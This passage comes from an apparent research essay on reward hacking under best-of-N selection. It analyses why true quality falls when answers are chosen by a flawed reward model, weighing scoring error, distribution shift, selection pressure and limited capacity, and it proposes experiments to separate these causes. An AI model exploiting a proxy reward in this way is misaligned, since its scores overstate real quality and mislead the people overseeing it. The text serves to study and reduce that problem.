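Some disagreements are about facts, though. Lewontin distinguishes analyzing causes that act together from deciding which of two alternative causes is at work, such as whether a disorder comes from one rare gene or many common ones. Best-of-N involves both problems. The expected true reward V(N) combines the reward-by-rank curve Q, which the two models determine, with weights that N and the selection rule determine. The curve and the weights act together, so the blame can't be meaningfully divided between them. But researchers can investigate why Q falls in the upper tail.

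A reward model may score answers wrongly for several reasons. It may have seen too few answers like the likely winners during training, or it may be too limited to represent the right ranking. It may also have learned a mistake that annotators make consistently, or its errors may come from chance events in training. Scoring error and distribution shift overlap when the training data lacks answers like the likely winners. In the toy case, if labels for unfamiliar answers taught the reward model to recognize the worthless answer, it would give that answer the correct score shown in the first table. Missing training data is therefore one possible cause of scoring errors, but how many of the harmful errors it causes is an open question.

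Winner shift doesn't seem to be a cause in its own right. It can't cause the scoring errors, because the reward model scores every candidate before the program picks one, and each candidate would get the same score whether or not it was picked. Lewis holds that one event can depend causally on another only if the two are distinct, meaning that they share no part. Winner shift and selection don't seem distinct. When a program favours high scores, the difference between its selected answers and ordinary ones is part of what selecting means, and nobody can change that difference without changing the models, N or the rule.

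Winner shift is therefore better understood as a description of selection. Pool shift is a separate cause, because a developer can switch base models without changing N. A shortage of labels for likely winners is also a separate cause, because it arises in training, before any selection. Researchers who favour the distribution-shift explanation can still use winner shift to describe how a larger N does harm, as long as they don't count it as a cause in addition to N.

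### Accounts that combine the causes

Some researchers treat the three explanations as parts of one account. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, propose the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, which attributes reward hacking to three interacting forces:

- **Objective compression** is the loss of information when a simple score stands in for many goals, such as truthfulness, tone and safety.
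- **Optimization amplification** is search pressure that pushes a system towards answers the score misjudges.
- **Evaluator–policy co-adaptation** occurs when the language model and its evaluator adapt to each other in repeated rounds and end up with shared blind spots.

Compression roughly corresponds to scoring error and amplification to selection pressure. Distribution shift arises through amplification because, according to Wang and colleagues, strong optimization leads to answers with little coverage in the evaluator's training data. Co-adaptation does not occur in a single use of best-of-N, because both models stay fixed.

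Reward hacking is easier to avoid than the hypothesis suggests. Wahi points out that a single score can rank answers perfectly for a particular task, so compression doesn't prove that hacking will occur. Even a score that loses information can be safe, such as one that rates a valid proof and a fabricated one the same, an example from Wang and colleagues. If every score equalled the average true reward of the answers that receive it, Q would rise with the score, and V(N) could never fall.

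Suppose the reward model in the toy case can't distinguish the worthless answer from answers worth more than 0.99. This mixed group is worth about 0.90 on average. If the reward model gave the group that score, it would rank the group below the answers worth between 0.90 and 0.99, and V(N) would approach 0.99 as N grew. Quality declines only if the reward model also overvalues some group of answers that it can't distinguish.

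*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, also combines the three explanations. It treats reward hacking as a problem of making decisions with an imperfect model. A reward model that predicts preferences well for the answers it learned from may still give poor results for the answers that optimization favours. The review compares this to selective inference, the branch of statistics that studies how to draw conclusions about results chosen because they looked interesting. The comparison is helpful, but on its own it doesn't predict which reward models will cause a decline.

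Wahi is more specific about the role of distance. He treats distance from the base model as a possible control on error, not as a universal cause of it. If the difference between score and true reward always lies within a range of width M, moving the selected answers a KL divergence of d away from the base model can change the average overestimate by at most

M√(d/2)

In the toy case M is 1. At N = 10 the bound allows the average overestimate to grow by 0.84, but it grows by 0.009. From N = 20 onward the bound is above 1, which is more than the largest possible error, so it gives no information.

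Wahi's numerical example shows why distance is a poor guide to harm. The base model has five possible outputs and an average true reward of 0.31. It produces a worthless output half the time and the best output, worth 0.9, 16% of the time. One scorer rates two rare, poor outputs highest, while another rates the common worthless output highest.

| Scorer | KL divergence at N = 8 | True reward at N = 8 | True reward at N = 100 |
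|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates rare outputs | 1.11 nats | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Overrates a common output | 0.67 nats | 0.003 | 0.00 |

At N = 8, the scorer that moves the selected answers further from the base model more than doubles their quality, while nearly all the answers selected by the other scorer are worthless. The difference comes from which outputs each scorer misjudges. Rare overrated outputs reduce quality at larger N, when the pool regularly includes them.

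### Crossing reward models with base models

To find out why Q falls among the highest scores, an experiment has to change Q. Varying N on a saved pool leaves Q the same and shows only how much harm results from it, because Q already determines V(N) at every N. Q also determines the result of any other selection rule that uses only the order of the scores, so switching to such a rule can't explain the fall either.

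A more informative experiment would cross reward models with base models. Researchers could train one reward model on answers from base model A and another on answers from base model B, using the same initial weights, problems and number of labels. Both reward models would then score answers from both base models on new problems with verifiable solutions. Adding several existing reward models would test whether the results apply beyond this pair. The pool of saved answers to each problem should be much larger than the largest N, so that the results don't depend on a single top answer per problem.

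The comparison also needs to match the pools for difficulty, because a reward model may do worse with one base model if that model's answers are harder to judge in general. Researchers could choose problems on which both base models give the same share of correct answers and the reward model correctly ranks the same share of mixed pairs (one correct answer and one incorrect) from each base model. As shown earlier, these two numbers determine accuracy at N = 1 and N = 2. The matched curves therefore agree at those two points, and any gap at larger N must come from how the errors are spread across the ranks.

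Matching is also subject to a winner's curse. If researchers choose problems because the measured accuracies agree, some of that agreement will be luck. They should match on one half of the saved answers and measure V(N) on the other.

If the reward model's own errors cause a decline, the decline should appear with both base models. If pool shift causes it, each reward model should do better on answers from the base model it learned from, even when the pools are equally difficult. The audit by Gui and colleagues, described earlier, came close to this design. They found that one reward model could raise accuracy with one base model and lower it with another, which counts against the idea that the errors belong to the reward model alone. But they used existing reward models and didn't match the pools for difficulty, so the result doesn't establish that pool shift was the cause.

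Even a clear result from the crossed experiment could show that a pairing matters without showing whether length, layout or style of reasoning made one base model's answers unfamiliar. Taylor (2006) describes the same difficulty in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*. He criticizes Lewontin's examples for blurring the line between effects and measurable factors, which he says hides how hard it is to get from differences between plant varieties and locations to the genetic and environmental factors behind them.

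### Labelling winners or random answers

A second experiment would test whether the harmful errors come from missing training data. It would take a reward model that causes a decline and retrain it with extra labels of two kinds. The steps are:

1. Run best-of-N on a set of training problems, at an N where quality has clearly fallen.
2. Mark the selected answers right or wrong and add them to the original training data. For a control group, do the same with an equal number of random answers to the same problems.
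3. Retrain the reward model on each data set, from the same initial weights and for the same number of steps.
4. Draw new pools for unseen problems and run best-of-N with each retrained reward model.

The last step needs new winners because a retrained reward model may stop overrating the old ones and start overrating others. Using the same problems in both groups avoids the ambiguity in the study by Aouad and colleagues, where more labels also meant more prompts.

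In the toy case, 600 random answers would include 0.6 worthless ones on average, while 600 winners at N = 1,000 would include about 380. If the reward model can learn to recognize worthless answers, labelled winners should help far more than labelled random answers.

The reward model's limited capacity complicates the interpretation. Ackermann and colleagues show that a reward model that can't match human preferences everywhere has to compromise between different kinds of answer. Labelling winners would shift the compromise in their favour, so it could reduce the decline even if the original data had included many similar answers. Researchers could distinguish limited capacity from a lack of similar answers in the original data by repeating the experiment with a larger reward model and also measuring accuracy on ordinary answers. If capacity is the limit, the smaller model should get better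 on likely winners but worse on ordinary answers, and the larger one should avoid much of that trade-off.

Coste and colleagues explain that researchers usually use a much larger model as the true reward, in place of human judges, because human preferences are too complex for a small reward model to capture. This choice limits how closely the reward model can match the true reward. Adding a condition in which both models have the same size and design would remove the limit, since the reward model could then in principle match the true reward exactly.

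Repeating the training with different random seeds would separate errors due to chance from errors that every run shares, as with the ensembles described earlier.

The table gives a version of each explanation that evidence could disprove, unlike the weaker claim that a decline requires ranking errors, which is a mathematical fact.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
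|---|---|---|
| The errors belong to the reward model | A reward model that causes a decline does so with every base model | The same reward model causes a decline with some base models but not others |
| Pool shift | At equal difficulty, declines are later or milder on answers from the base model used in training | Declines are just as early and severe on familiar answers |
| Too few labels for likely winners | Labelling winners helps much more than labelling random answers, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere | Both kinds of label help equally |
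| Limited capacity | Labelling winners lowers accuracy on ordinary answers, and a larger reward model avoids this | A small reward model learns to judge winners and stays accurate on ordinary answers |
| Selection pressure is enough, given ordinary scoring errors | Nearly every pairing declines at large N, and gentler selection prevents it | Many pairings keep improving at large N, or decline from N = 2 |

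The last prediction looks doubtful in this strong form. As described earlier, four reward models kept improving average accuracy up to N = 8,192, while four others did harm from N = 2 onward. Selection pressure still explains why a given system does worse at one N than at another.

### Retraining over several rounds

The existing experiment closest to labelling winners comes from reinforcement learning. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies a process in which developers repeatedly collect preferences on a language model's latest answers, retrain the reward model and train the language model again. As in the proposed experiment, the new labels cover answers that optimization has favoured.

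The language model was a 410-million-parameter version of Pythia. In each of four rounds, it wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model judged them in place of humans. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new reward model, with a nominal 70 or 160 million parameters, on those judgements. They repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

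True quality rose over the rounds and overoptimization decreased, as expected if missing coverage was a cause. For most methods the gains became smaller after three rounds, and every version still showed some overoptimization after four. The remaining overoptimization could be due to the reward models' limited capacity, because the judge was at least 40 times as large. But the language model also changed in every round, so its outputs may have kept exposing new errors in the reward models.

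The results for different ways of combining the data are inconclusive. Training on the data from all rounds gave much better results than the alternatives, but by the fourth round it also gave the reward model four times as many comparisons as training on the latest data alone. Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the amount of data constant by sampling from every round. This method performed worst of all when each round of language-model training started from the previous round's model.

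The experiment would need a control group with equally many extra comparisons between the original language model's answers to separate the effect of the kind of label from the effect of the number of labels. This control would be easier to interpret with best-of-N because the base model would stay the same throughout, so any difference between the two groups would have to come from the labels.
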